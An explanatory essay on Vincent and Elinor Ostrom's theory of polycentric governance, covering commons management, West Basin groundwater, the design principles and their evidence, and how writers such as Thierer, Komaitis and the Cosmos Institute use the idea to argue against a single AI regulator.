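# Ostrom's polycentric governance and its use in arguments about governing AI

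## What did the Ostroms mean by polycentric governance?

Polycentric governance is government by many formally independent decision centres, such as cities, courts, agencies, professional associations and users' groups, which take account of one another and have ways to settle their conflicts. The political scientist Vincent Ostrom (1919–2012) developed the idea from 1961, at first to explain how American metropolitan areas run their public services. Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), his wife and closest colleague at Indiana University, applied it to fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and won the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics. Writers on AI policy now cite both of them to argue against having a single AI regulator.

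Readers often treat two of the Ostroms' claims as one. In her best-known book, Elinor Ostrom argues that people who share a natural resource can often write and enforce the rules for it themselves. In his early work, Vincent Ostrom argues that many overlapping authorities can function as one system with nobody in charge of everything. A village that manages its own pasture is evidence for her claim but has little bearing on his. Evidence for his claim includes a group of cities that buy police patrols from their county, which involves no shared natural resource.

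### The tragedy of the commons

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to all. A herder who adds a cow keeps the whole gain from it, while all the herders share the damage to the grass. Suppose there are ten herders, and each extra cow earns its owner 100 but does 200 worth of damage, shared equally. The owner gains 100 and loses 20, so the owner adds the cow. If all ten do this, each gains 100 and loses 200. Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons. It has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although everyone would do better if all cooperated than if none did.

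Many scholars and officials concluded that the only remedies were to divide the resource into private property or have a government limit its use. Elinor Ostrom (1990) disputed this in *Governing the Commons*. She wrote that neither the state nor the market uniformly succeeds in sustaining natural resources, and that some communities have done so for long periods with institutions that resemble neither. She objected that the prisoner's dilemma model treats the players as unable to change their situation. Prisoners cannot talk because the police keep them apart, but herders can meet, bargain and change their own rules. Whether they do so varies from place to place and can be determined only through fieldwork.

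Part of the confusion came from economists' usual division of goods into private and public. In a 1977 essay, reprinted in Vincent Ostrom's *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991), the Ostroms instead classified goods by how hard it is to keep people from benefiting and by whether one person's use leaves less for everyone else. They called the second property subtractability. Both properties are matters of degree, but combining them gives four types of goods.

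| | High subtractability: my use leaves less for you | Low subtractability: my use leaves as much for you |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to exclude people** | Common-pool resources: groundwater basins, ocean fisheries, oil pools | Public goods: national defence, weather forecasts, mosquito control |
| **Easy to exclude people** | Private goods: bread, shoes, cars | Toll goods: theatres, toll roads, cable television |

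The same substance can be more than one type of good. Water is a common-pool resource in an underground basin, but it becomes a toll good once a company has it in pipes. The type of a good also doesn't determine who owns it. A fishery may belong to a state, a firm, a village or nobody. Hardin's pasture belongs to nobody in particular, and his readers tended to assume the same of every commons.

### The definition of 1961

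Vincent Ostrom's original opponents were municipal reformers, who saw duplication and chaos in American metropolitan areas, with their hundreds of cities, counties and special districts. The reformers wanted to merge these into one government for each metropolitan area. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called this ideal "Gargantua" and asked whether the supposed chaos might have an order of its own.

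They used the word "polycentric" for "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". Formal independence alone does not make a system, however. The centres function as a system only to the extent that they take each other into account in competition, enter into contracts and cooperative ventures, or turn to central mechanisms to resolve conflicts. Whether a given set of governments does any of this is an empirical question. (The 1991 reprint has "mediating mechanisms" where the original has "central mechanisms". The new phrase is softer, but the article's examples in both versions include state courts and the state legislature.)

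Competition was possible because a city could provide a service without producing it. It could decide what policing its residents should have, and pay for it, without employing any officers. After the city of Lakewood incorporated in 1954, Los Angeles County began selling services to new cities by contract, including a standard package of one police car on continuous patrol. A dissatisfied city could produce the service itself or, for some services, hire a neighbouring city or a private firm. Cooperation was easiest where costs and benefits fell evenly. For instance, fire departments promised each other help with large fires, which might break out anywhere.

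In the article, Ostrom and colleagues were more guarded about harms that cross boundaries. A city that makes its factories control their smoke puts them at a competitive disadvantage against factories in neighbouring cities, so each city excuses its own inaction by pointing to the others. They accepted that such cases need government arrangements large enough to cover the whole problem, with sanctions if necessary. They also granted that a metropolitan government suits harbours, airports and mass transit, but complained that it handles small matters badly, taking two or three years to mend a pavement. They refused to declare in advance that either a metropolitan government or a polycentric system was better.

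Polycentric governance is easily confused with decentralisation and fragmentation. Under decentralisation, a centre delegates some of its authority and can take it back, whereas the units of a polycentric system hold authority in their own right. Fragmentation means only that there are many units, which may ignore or undercut one another. In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) named three conditions that many units must meet before they can be expected to perform efficiently: their boundaries match the reach of the goods they supply, they cooperate where cooperation benefits them all, and other arrangements exist for resolving their conflicts.

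That paper also addressed the suspicion that polycentricity means little or no government. Critics had read the 1961 article as a market model, and Ostrom replied that he had never proposed one and that markets fail to supply public goods. But he conceded that the article had neglected the general system of rules within which independent units adjust to one another. He took this element from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had used the term "polycentricity" before him. Somebody must hold the power to punish for laws to be enforced. A polycentric system gives many offices limited shares of that power and binds officials by law too, whereas a monocentric system gives one office the final monopoly.

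Even the Ostroms' own school never agreed on a single definition of polycentric governance. The political scientist Michael McGinnis (2016) drew on the school's many writings in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* to define it as a system in which authorities with overlapping jurisdictions adjust to one another, and a regular social order emerges from their interactions. He treated that order as an ideal that actual systems only partly reach.

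### A groundwater basin on the California coast

West Basin, a body of groundwater beneath the coast of Los Angeles County, illustrates both of the Ostroms' claims. Elinor Ostrom's doctoral dissertation, *Public Entrepreneurship* (1965), followed the basin's water users from 1945 to the early 1960s.

In 1945 some 310 enterprises made up the basin's water industry. Ten oil companies took 36 per cent of the groundwater, and farms, factories, cities and private water companies took most of the rest. Together they pumped about 75,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), while under 30,000 acre-feet of fresh water flowed in. Seawater made up much of the difference. About 400,000 acre-feet of it entered the basin between 1932 and 1945, killing lawns in schools and parks. A pumper who held back left more for the neighbours and weakened its own legal claim, since claims rested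 on past use. Nobody knew how much was being pumped in total, because firms kept their well records secret from competitors.

The first new body was the West Basin Water Association, which the large pumpers founded in 1945. Members' dues and votes depended on how much they pumped. The association could not force anyone to pump less, but it gave rivals a place to share what they knew and negotiate remedies for the whole basin, which no single firm or city could offer.

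Pumpers would not cut back until they had other water to use. The Metropolitan Water District, a public wholesaler, had plenty from the Colorado River. To bring the whole area into it as one member, the pumpers needed a public body with the power to tax, so a voluntary association would not do. Inland towns, where the wells were still fresh, saw no reason to pay, and a first attempt to create a district failed. Voters in the worst-hit areas set up a smaller district in November 1947. The inland towns asked to join within two years, and river water arrived in 1949.

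Two water companies and a city had sued the other known pumpers in October 1945, and the court could establish how much each party pumped, fix its rights and bind those who refused to agree. The court made a state agency its referee, and the agency's 1952 report gave the basin its first reliable figures. The report also recommended cutting pumping from 90,000 acre-feet a year to 30,000. Most of the large producers objected, and a committee of the association spent three years negotiating a smaller cut. Forty-six producers, responsible for over 75 per cent of the pumping, finally agreed to cut theirs by a quarter.

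Blomquist and Ostrom (1985), in *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma*, singled out a clause under which that agreement bound nobody until 80 per cent had signed. A pumper could therefore promise restraint without the risk of being the only one to show it, which addressed the trap in Hardin's story. The state water agency then became "watermaster", a neutral monitor who measured everyone's pumping, so that rivals did not have to trust each other's numbers. In 1961 the court turned the bargain into a judgment that gave 99 parties rights to 64,000 acre-feet a year. One large producer, which had refused to sign and had pumped more in the meantime, appealed and lost.

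Those rights came to more than twice the referee's figure, so rationing alone could not save the basin. According to the 1961 article, no lawsuit in southern California had ever produced additional water. The county's Flood Control District had the engineers to try injecting fresh water into a line of wells, which would create an underground ridge of water to keep out the sea. The state legislature paid $750,000 for a one-mile trial, which had succeeded by the end of 1953. A full barrier would cost about $5 million to build and would be expensive to run, and no existing body had the right combination of boundaries, powers and representation to sustain it.

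Only the legislature could authorise a new kind of public body. In 1955 it passed an act that let local people create replenishment districts, but it did not take over the basin itself. A committee of water managers from across southern California had drafted the act. The Central and West Basin Water Replenishment District was formed in November 1959. It included the neighbouring Central Basin, through which West Basin's fresh water flows, so it covered people whose pumping affected West Basin's supply but who were not part of the earlier agreement. The district taxes every acre-foot pumped and buys water to put back into the ground.

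From 1961 pumping stayed below 60,000 acre-feet a year, and the salt water advanced more slowly. In 1965 Ostrom judged that the programme had reached its physical goals but was not economically optimal, because pumpers still had no incentive to count the full cost of their actions to others. Two decades later her student William Blomquist went back to the southern California basins. Ostrom reported in the preface to *Governing the Commons* that he found the institutions still operating and the basins in better condition.

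Blomquist and Ostrom called this a middle ground. The water producers designed most of the solution themselves, but they used public institutions at every stage. Without a court to bind the holdout or a legislature willing to grant taxing power, the association would have had little beyond persuasion.

### The eight design principles

For *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom compared many more cases, including Swiss mountain meadows, Japanese village forests, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, some of them very old. She had hoped to find specific rules that successful communities shared, but the rules differed too much from place to place. She instead identified more general features that long-lasting institutions had and failed ones lacked. She called these features design principles, though the farmers and fishers had not consciously followed them.

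Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the list against 91 later studies, found good support for it and proposed a revision. Elinor Ostrom adopted their changes, which split each of the principles on boundaries, local fit and monitoring in two. West Basin can illustrate most of the revised list.

1. Clear boundaries, of the users and of the resource. Everyone knows who may draw on it (the parties to the judgment) and where it ends (a fault zone marks West Basin off from Central Basin, although some water crosses it).
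2. Rules that fit local conditions, and costs in proportion to benefits. An exchange pool let a producer that could not easily switch to imported water buy pumping rights from one that could. Under the pump tax, whoever takes most pays most towards refilling the basin.
3. Collective choice. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them. The pumpers negotiated their own cut after rejecting the referee's.
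4. Monitoring of the users and of the resource, by people who are users themselves or answer to them. The watermaster reports what each producer pumped, and also how high the water stands and how far the salt has come. The producers pay two-thirds of the cost.
5. Graduated sanctions. Penalties start very low and rise with repetition. An irrigation village might charge a farmer a token fine for taking water out of turn, and shut the farmer's gate for a season after the fourth offence.
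6. Quick, cheap, local ways to resolve conflicts. A respected neighbour who settles a quarrel over a ditch the same afternoon is the model. West Basin fits badly, since its lawsuit lasted sixteen years, though the association's committees gave the parties somewhere closer to home to bargain.
7. Minimal recognition of rights. Government accepts that users may make their own rules. The California court made the pumpers' agreement the basis of its judgment and did not impose the referee's plan.
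8. Nested enterprises. Where a resource is closely tied to a larger system, governance has several layers. The association served one basin, the replenishment district two, and the Metropolitan Water District a large part of southern California.

The first six principles concern what users do among themselves, and a remote village could in theory satisfy them without any outside authority. The last two, recognition of rights and nesting, connect the two claims. A government can recognise the users' right to make rules only if there are at least two decision centres and the larger leaves room for the smaller. Nesting adds more centres, each with a wider reach than the local body. McGinnis read Elinor Ostrom as concluding that community self-governance was likely to last only inside a wider polycentric system, where people can make decisions and settle disputes at several levels.

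Users who govern a commons usually need a polycentric order around them, but a polycentric order may contain no commons and no self-governing users, as the Lakewood contracts show. Nesting, which places small bodies inside larger ones, is also narrower than what Vincent Ostrom had in mind. The metropolitan areas he described were full of authorities that stood side by side, overlapped and competed. The success of a well-run fishery is little evidence of whether such authorities will control smoke that drifts from one jurisdiction to another.

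## How strong is the evidence, and how far does it reach?

Most of the Ostroms' evidence concerns Elinor Ostrom's claim that users can govern a shared resource themselves. The best-known test of Vincent Ostrom's claim that many overlapping authorities can work as one system examined American policing in the 1970s.

### Police departments

The municipal reformers expected merged police forces to gain economies of scale. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested this in Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis by comparing neighbourhoods under small departments with similar neighbourhoods under a large one. Other researchers repeated the comparison in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Using several indicators, none of the researchers found a case in which a large centralised department outperformed the smaller ones.

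A wider study covered 80 metropolitan areas. Residents rarely received the same service from more than one department, so the reformers were mostly wrong about duplication. Areas with many separate forces doing the direct work, such as patrol, got more output from the same inputs. For crime laboratories and radio communication, areas with only a few suppliers did better, probably because a laboratory is expensive and can serve many forces. The police studies therefore support dividing work according to the scale that suits it, but give no general reason to prefer small units.

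The police studies compared existing departments, and suburbs with their own police may differ from city neighbourhoods in ways that matching did not account for. The studies are good evidence that many forces can share a metropolitan area without chaos. But patrols mainly benefit local residents, so the studies did not test whether independent authorities can control a harm that one passes on to another, such as the drifting factory smoke in the 1961 article.

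### Irrigation systems and forests

Shui Yan Tang's *Institutions and Collective Action in Irrigation Systems* used 47 detailed case studies from around the world to compare systems run by farmers with those run by government agencies. By Elinor Ostrom's later count, 18 of 25 farmer-run systems (72 per cent) performed well, against 7 of 12 government-run ones. She gave the figure for government-run systems as 40 per cent, but 7 of 12 is 58 per cent. Seven may be the number that performed badly, since 5 of 12 is 42 per cent. The gap is therefore either 14 or 30 percentage points, and with so few systems, chance could produce either.

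The evidence from Nepal is better. Wai Fung Lam (1998) compared irrigation systems run by farmers with those run by agencies, scoring them on their physical condition, their crops and how much water reached the farmers at the tail end, who get only what those upstream leave them. Lam adjusted for differences in the environment because agencies might have taken on the harder sites. The farmer-run systems still did better on all three measures, and a later analysis of 229 systems confirmed the result. Farmers who ran their own systems met every year, appointed monitors and punished rule-breakers.

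Tanya Hayes (2006) found no statistical difference in vegetation density between 76 legally protected government forests and 87 forests that had other uses and a mixture of public, private and communal owners. Foresters rated each forest's density on a five-point scale just after measuring sample plots there. This is evidence against the view that only a state reserve can save a forest, but it doesn't show that communities do better than states, because the comparison group included public and private land.

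Gibson, Williams and Ostrom (2005) found a strong correlation between monitoring and denser forest across 178 groups of forest users, even after allowing for how organised each group was and how much it depended on the forest. But the condition of a forest can also affect whether people monitor it. Cox and colleagues discuss Agrawal and Chhatre's study of 95 community forests in India, in which forests with guards were in worse condition than those without, probably because villagers hired guards once their forest was already degraded.

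### A commons in the laboratory

An experiment can settle the direction of cause, because the researcher decides who may talk and who may punish. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, reported on a game that turns Hardin's pasture into an investment problem. Each of eight players receives *e* tokens per round. A token invested outside the commons earns a fixed return *w*. The return on a token in the commons depends on how many tokens everyone has put there. A player who puts in *x* tokens, when the group puts in *X* altogether, earns

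*w*(*e* − *x*) + (*x*/*X*)*F*(*X*)

where *F*(*X*) is the total yield of the commons. The standard version has *w* = 5 and *F*(*X*) = 23*X* − 0.25*X*². Each token in the commons then returns 23 − 0.25*X*. It could have earned 5 outside, so its surplus is 18 − 0.25*X*, and the surplus for the whole group is 18*X* − 0.25*X*². This is greatest at 36 tokens, where each token yields a surplus of 9 and the group gains 324.

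Self-interest leads the players past that point. Suppose the total is 36 and a player with 4 tokens in the commons adds a fifth. The surplus per token falls from 9 to 8.75. The player's own surplus rises by 7.75, from 36 to 43.75, while the other seven players, who have 32 tokens between them, together lose 8. Adding a token stops benefiting a player only when everyone has put in 8, for a total of 64. Each token then yields a surplus of 2, and a player who added a ninth would get 15.75 instead of 16. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own contribution. The group's surplus is then 128, about two-fifths of its maximum.

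Players who could not communicate did even worse than this, putting in more than 64 tokens. In another version, players went through ten rounds in silence and could then meet face to face before deciding privately at their terminals. Talking raised joint returns a great deal, although in theory it should have made no difference, since nobody could enforce a promise. Players learned only the group's total after each round, so when it was too high, they scolded whoever was responsible without knowing who it was.

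The researchers also tried punishment without talk, letting players pay a fee to fine someone else. Players often paid it, which purely selfish players would never do. The fines raised the gross yield, but the players used them so heavily that net returns fell. A few fines seem to have been revenge on people who had cooperated. The best results came from groups that could talk and decide for themselves whether to use fines. Those that adopted a system of their own reached 90 per cent of the optimum, after subtracting the cost of the fines. Since these groups chose their system, they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

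Most of the players were university students, so Juan-Camilo Cardenas took a version of the game to rural schoolhouses in Colombia, where over 200 people who used local forests made decisions about harvesting trees. Their results broadly matched the students'. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) then compared talk with regulation. In five villages the players could talk after the opening rounds. In five others the experimenters announced a limit, set at the level that was best for the group. Players there faced a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round, and the others never learned of any penalty. The villagers under the rule took more from the forest than those who had only talked.

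The rule that failed in that experiment had weak enforcement and no discussion, so the result is not a case against outside regulation in general, though it is often read as one. A one-in-sixteen chance of inspection is realistic for a forest in a poor country. The experiment does not show how a well-enforced rule would have done, or one that the villagers had negotiated first, as the pumpers of West Basin did.

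There is some evidence that behaviour in such games carries over to real resources. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2008) studied fishers on a lake in north-eastern Brazil and found that those who contributed more to the group in a game also used nets with a wider mesh, which let young fish escape.

What happens in larger groups is much less clear. Libecap and Wiggins (1984) found that firms drilling into the same oil pool cooperated voluntarily only when there were fewer than five of them. Groups of ten or twelve cooperated only when state law made them, and the hundreds of firms in the East Texas fields did not cooperate at all. West Basin's hundreds of users did reach an agreement, but a minority of them did most of the pumping. Elinor Ostrom's handbook chapter *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* lists the effects of group size and of differences among members as the two major remaining puzzles.

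### Reviews of the design principles

Elinor Ostrom derived her eight principles from cases whose outcomes she already knew, so later studies are a better test. In *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas (2009) read 112 such studies and rated 83 as supportive, 20 as neutral and 9 as negative. Most of the criticism was theoretical. Ostrom described the result as support from two-thirds of the studies, although 83 of 112 is nearly three-quarters.

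For the version they published in 2010, Cox and colleagues also coded 77 individual cases. They recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. Many cases lacked information on some principles, so the totals vary by principle.

| Principle | Present in successful cases | Present in failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
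| Clear boundaries of the user group | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Government recognises users' right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Monitors who answer to the users are common in successes and rare in failures, so their presence helps distinguish the two. Nesting is common in both. It was the only principle whose link with success missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065), and recognition of rights did only slightly better. The evidence is therefore weakest for the two principles that connect the Ostroms' claims. Perhaps most communities now have layers of government above them, and success depends on whether those layers help.

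The reviews share the weaknesses of the studies they drew on. Researchers choose which villages to write about, and often look at only one or two. A chapter in the National Research Council's *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) gives the example of a village that is very unequal and runs its irrigation well. Nobody can tell from one such village whether inequality helps, hurts or makes no difference. The reviewers came from Ostrom's institute at Indiana University, though they took precautions against bias, such as keeping the lower score when two coders disagreed about how far a study supported the principles.

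Cox and colleagues concluded that the principles make success more likely but don't guarantee it, and that they omit important factors. Several studies, for instance, found that cooperation weakened as a community's ties to outside markets grew. The review covered only community-managed resources. The researchers thought some principles, such as conflict resolution and a fair match of costs to benefits, might plausibly apply at larger scales, but they had not tested this.

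### How polycentric systems go wrong

Elinor Ostrom warned against excessive optimism, writing that many groups had struggled and failed to govern a commons. Simple prescriptions could fail too, she wrote, whether they handed resources to government, private owners or local communities. In Mpigi District in Uganda, decentralisation from above left local officials and users uninformed, and deforestation followed. She thought uniform remedies were ineffective, and this applies to polycentric governance as well.

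Later members of the Ostroms' school have studied failure more systematically. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (2023), by Baldwin, Thiel, McGinnis and others, reviewed 112 articles that examined polycentric systems directly (coincidentally the same number as in the 2009 review). Many of the case studies found that polycentric arrangements helped people use resources sustainably or adapt to change, often provided there were effective ways to coordinate. Others found the arrangements ineffective or found that they made matters worse.

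At least a dozen studies found coordination burdensome, because more bodies mean more meetings and negotiations. At least eight found weak accountability. According to Evan Lieberman (2011), divided responsibility in South Africa's response to infectious disease let each level of government leave the work to others. At least seven studies described how marginal groups were excluded because they lacked the time and money to follow decisions through many forums, and at least four found that powerful interests could use the system to their own advantage. Several described stalemate, since each additional body with a veto can block a decision. But nearly a dozen studies found that polycentric systems gave people room to experiment and learn, though several added that this happened only where the decision centres had working links with each other.

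Performance also depended on the kind of problem. Baldwin and colleagues cite a study by Sandström, Söderberg and Nilsson (2020), which found that polycentric governance worked well when policies at different levels of government conflicted, but less well when a problem crossed boundaries between jurisdictions at the same level. Drifting smoke is an example of the second kind of problem.

None of this shows how often polycentric governance succeeds. The literature consists mainly of single case studies, which researchers picked because they were interesting, and only 33 of the 112 articles stated a hypothesis to test. Most covered two years or less, although advocates expect the benefits of learning and adaptation to build up over time. The few longer studies found mixed results. Lobster fishers in Maine could change their rules in response to results, and their system lasted, while governance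 declined in Nova Scotia, where fishers had less opportunity to do so. At Australia's Great Barrier Reef, small, unintended changes gradually made a polycentric system less able to deal with the reef's problems.

### Climate change

Elinor Ostrom applied polycentric governance to greenhouse gases in a 2009 World Bank working paper and a 2010 article in *Global Environmental Change*. Theorists of collective action had usually concluded that only a global agreement would work, because whoever cuts emissions pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit of a cooler climate, including those who do nothing.

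Ostrom accepted that a global agreement on emissions would help, but negotiations were slow, and she thought useful work could begin before they succeeded. Some of the benefits of cutting emissions are local. A family that insulates its house pays less for heating, and a city that reduces traffic has cleaner air, so both have reasons to act without a treaty. Many separate programmes would also allow governments to compare results and copy what worked. People are also more willing to make sacrifices when they can see others making them, which is easier in a city or region than across the whole world. She doubted that a policy made only at the global level could build the trust this requires.

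She also set out the risks. Factories might move to places with laxer rules, taking their emissions with them (economists call this leakage). Policies might contradict one another, certifiers might approve reductions that never happened, and some governments would still free-ride on others' efforts.

*The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, a later defence of her argument, credits polycentric systems with six advantages over national governments that try to direct climate policy from the centre. Decision makers compete, cooperate and learn from each other's experiments; citizens see the results as legitimate and help to produce them; the system withstands shocks; and good outcomes can emerge that nobody planned. These are reasons to expect polycentric climate policy to work, but they don't show whether it has cut emissions.

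Researchers on polycentric governance have studied climate and water more than any other policy areas, and Baldwin and colleagues list several climate and energy studies among those that found poor performance. Sunderlin and colleagues (2015) looked at local projects meant to preserve tropical forests as stores of carbon. The projects struggled because clearing the land often paid better and its ownership was unclear. Local organisers could do little about either problem without help from national governments and international money.

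The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report* for 2018 estimated the total effect of pledges by individual cities, regions and companies. If they all kept their pledges, emissions in 2030 would be 0.2 to 0.7 billion tonnes a year lower than if countries only met their national pledges. That is at most a little over 1 per cent of the world's emissions when the report was published. The reduction is small partly because these pledges overlap with national ones. A city's cuts, for example, usually count towards its country's target. The report estimated that emissions could be up to 19 billion tonnes a year lower than under existing policies, but only if international initiatives among cities, regions and companies recruited many more members and met their goals.

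## How is the idea used against a single AI regulator?

Since the Ostroms died in 2012, other writers have applied their argument to AI. Most reason much as Elinor Ostrom did about climate change, when she argued that cities, regions and countries should act without waiting for a treaty. Together, these writers rely on four premises.

1. Knowledge is dispersed. A hospital learns how an AI tool fails on its own wards by using it there, and a distant regulator cannot know this in advance.
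2. Parallel rules allow learning. If several governments try different rules, each can see what worked elsewhere and copy it.
3. A single centre can fail. The companies it oversees may capture it, so that it serves their interests, or it may simply make a mistake that nobody else has the power to correct.
4. Action need not wait for universal agreement. A profession or a country can start now, whereas a worldwide treaty may take decades.

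The usual conclusion is that many decision centres should govern AI. But these premises are reasons against having only one regulator, not against having a central regulator alongside others. They also don't settle what happens when the centres disagree. Vincent Ostrom held that many centres form a system only if they take account of one another and have ways to settle their conflicts, so the argument needs a fifth premise that the centres governing AI would meet these conditions.

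Writers also mean different things by a "single regulator". Some oppose a global body, some a national agency and some a single rulebook, and one of these can exist without the others. The European Union's AI Act, for example, is one rulebook, but authorities in each member country enforce much of it.

### A world authority for AI

An early version of the argument came from Indiana University, where the legal scholar Scott Shackelford belonged to the research workshop the Ostroms had founded. In *Governing AI*, Shackelford and Dockery (2019) observed that states, countries and international bodies were all considering rules for AI with little sense of how their efforts could reinforce one another. They called for "nested governance", particularly among the United States, the European Union and China, and gave special attention to self-driving cars. They objected to too little coordination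 rather than too much central power.

Elinor Ostrom used "nested" to describe small bodies inside larger ones. No larger body has authority over the United States, the European Union and China, so an arrangement among them would more closely resemble Vincent Ostrom's neighbouring cities, although those cities could take a dispute to a state court.

Later writers opposed a specific proposal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three of OpenAI's founders had called for an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* describes these calls, but says that consolidating international governance is premature and that the existing decentralised efforts are beneficial.

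Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, went further in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He argued that a global regulatory authority would be unwise and unlikely to work, because countries would not give up capabilities that their adversaries were developing. He accepted that international agreements could help against some malicious uses of AI, and that narrow export controls had a place. Otherwise he proposed relying on constant communication between governments and developers, and on soft law from professional and standards bodies. Committees would coordinate these efforts but would not be regulators themselves.

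Thierer took the case for polycentric governance from a 2020 paper by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, which also weighs the case for centralisation. He quoted its summary of two arguments, that initiatives can begin to have effects at different scales and that governments can experiment and learn from one another. He then called polycentricity "just another way of conceptualizing the various decentralized governance ideas and soft-law mechanisms" that he favoured.

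That is a much narrower idea than the Ostroms'. Soft law can be part of a polycentric system, but the Ostroms' examples also include courts, taxes and enforceable contracts. In West Basin, a voluntary association filled the role of soft law, and a court then made the cuts binding on everyone. Thierer also doubts that rival countries would obey a world regulator, but that argument doesn't depend on polycentricity.

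The idea of a global body came up again in September 2026, when the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led a call for stronger controls on frontier AI. Leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries signed it. They wanted mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reporting. They also proposed exploring a new international institution, which could set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when a model crossed a capability threshold. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) considered the testing and standards essential but questioned the new institution.

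Komaitis's model is the internet, where separate organisations write technical standards, allocate addresses and coordinate domain names, and none of them runs the whole network. In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet, and the first response was uncoordinated. Many networks, industries and countries then set up their own incident-response teams rather than a world cybersecurity authority, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST helped the teams share information across borders.

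Komaitis wants AI safety institutes to develop in a similar way. Governments would still set binding rules, but many countries would have their own evaluators, using methods consistent enough that results from London and Nairobi could be compared. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a failure in a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. Komaitis's proposal is closer to the Ostroms' idea than Thierer's is, because it includes both binding rules and a means of coordination.

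Komaitis concedes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and this weakens the analogy between them. An incident-response team can usually repair its own network once it learns of a weakness. An evaluator in Nairobi cannot repair a California company's model, and may not even be able to test it unless the company agrees or a government forces it to. If the evaluator finds a serious danger, someone with authority over the company still has to act. A network of evaluators could make that authority better informed and harder to mislead, but could not replace it.

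### Governing AI where people use it

The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* opposes a single framework of rules meant to break the power of AI companies. The institute, which runs fellowships for people building AI, is just as critical of activists who would hand control of AI to the communities it affects. It argues that often nobody can say which community should decide, and that the people who come to meetings are rarely typical of that community. It prefers a liberal tradition, which it traces from Alexis de Tocqueville and the American federalists to Elinor Ostrom, in which no single body has authority over a whole area of life.

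The essay argues mainly from dispersed knowledge. In Ostrom's successful commons, the people who used the resource also governed it, and they learned what they needed to know by doing so. The institute infers that cancer specialists should govern the use of AI in cancer medicine, because they find out what the tools do by treating patients. It adds that successful commons had several overlapping checks, so that no single failure was fatal. Such overlap is central to polycentric governance, though it is not one of Ostrom's eight design principles.

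In the institute's examples, a medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices built on tools its members thought unsafe. An insurer could set a doctor's premium based on whether the doctor followed professional norms, and a purchasing officer could reject a product that fell short of a professional body's standards. AI companies would then have "many masters" to satisfy, and capturing one regulator would not be enough.

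The essay's claim that none of this requires a legislature to act is true only because legislatures and courts have already acted. American medical boards get their licensing powers from state laws, and doctors buy malpractice insurance because courts can hold them liable. Professional bodies therefore depend on public authority, much as the West Basin pumpers did.

A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay raises another difficulty. The people Ostrom studied benefited from using a resource and also wanted to preserve it, but taxi drivers may say self-driving cars are unsafe because they want to keep their jobs. Cancer specialists may have similar reasons to reject a tool that does part of their work, so a profession's knowledge does not make it a neutral judge.

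Having several centres of authority does not rule out capture by companies either. It is safer than having one only if the same company cannot capture them all. A large company can afford lobbyists in many state capitals, and a small legislature may have few experts of its own. Wu (2025) argues in the *Harvard National Security Journal* that emerging AI norms let private companies embed themselves in public policymaking, even though American states, rather than the federal government, have led on regulation.

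The institute limits its argument to the use of AI. It accepts that professional bodies, however many there are, cannot change the fact that a handful of companies control the most powerful models. It also leaves two matters to governments, acting alone or together: the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It supports this division with Ostrom's idea of nested enterprises, in which local bodies operate within larger ones. Around Valencia in Spain, for example, local associations share out the water in each irrigation canal, and a water court above them has settled disputes between communities for at least five centuries. A national agency for frontier AI safety would fit this scheme as long as it did not also try to direct how cancer specialists use AI.

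### Should national law override state law?

American state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The subjects ranged from faked videos to AI systems that escape control. If overlapping authority is a virtue, federal preemption of state AI laws has a drawback, because it removes decision centres and the experiments they might have run. Thierer recommended polycentric governance for the world in 2023, yet he supports preemption within the United States.

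*How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025), comments submitted to Congress in April 2025, offered two options. Congress could override state and local rules that interfered with interstate commerce in AI, or it could temporarily suspend certain new federal and state AI rules. At the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that September, Thierer (2025) asked Congress to override state regulation of frontier models and the companies that make them. A federal standards agency and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would oversee them instead. States would keep their general laws on consumer protection and discrimination, and could make policy on AI in policing, schools and elections.

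Americans often call the states laboratories, because each can try a policy and the others can see how it works. Thierer argued in the September testimony that this ideal fails when one or two large states in effect set the rules for the whole country. Suppose California requires a safety test before a model's release and Texas does not. A company that sells one model nationwide will run the test, because building a second model for Texas or leaving the California market would cost more. Texans then live under California's rule, and nobody can compare a state that has the test with one that doesn't. Thierer cites a similar argument that the legal scholar Dan Burk made in 1997 about state regulation of the internet.

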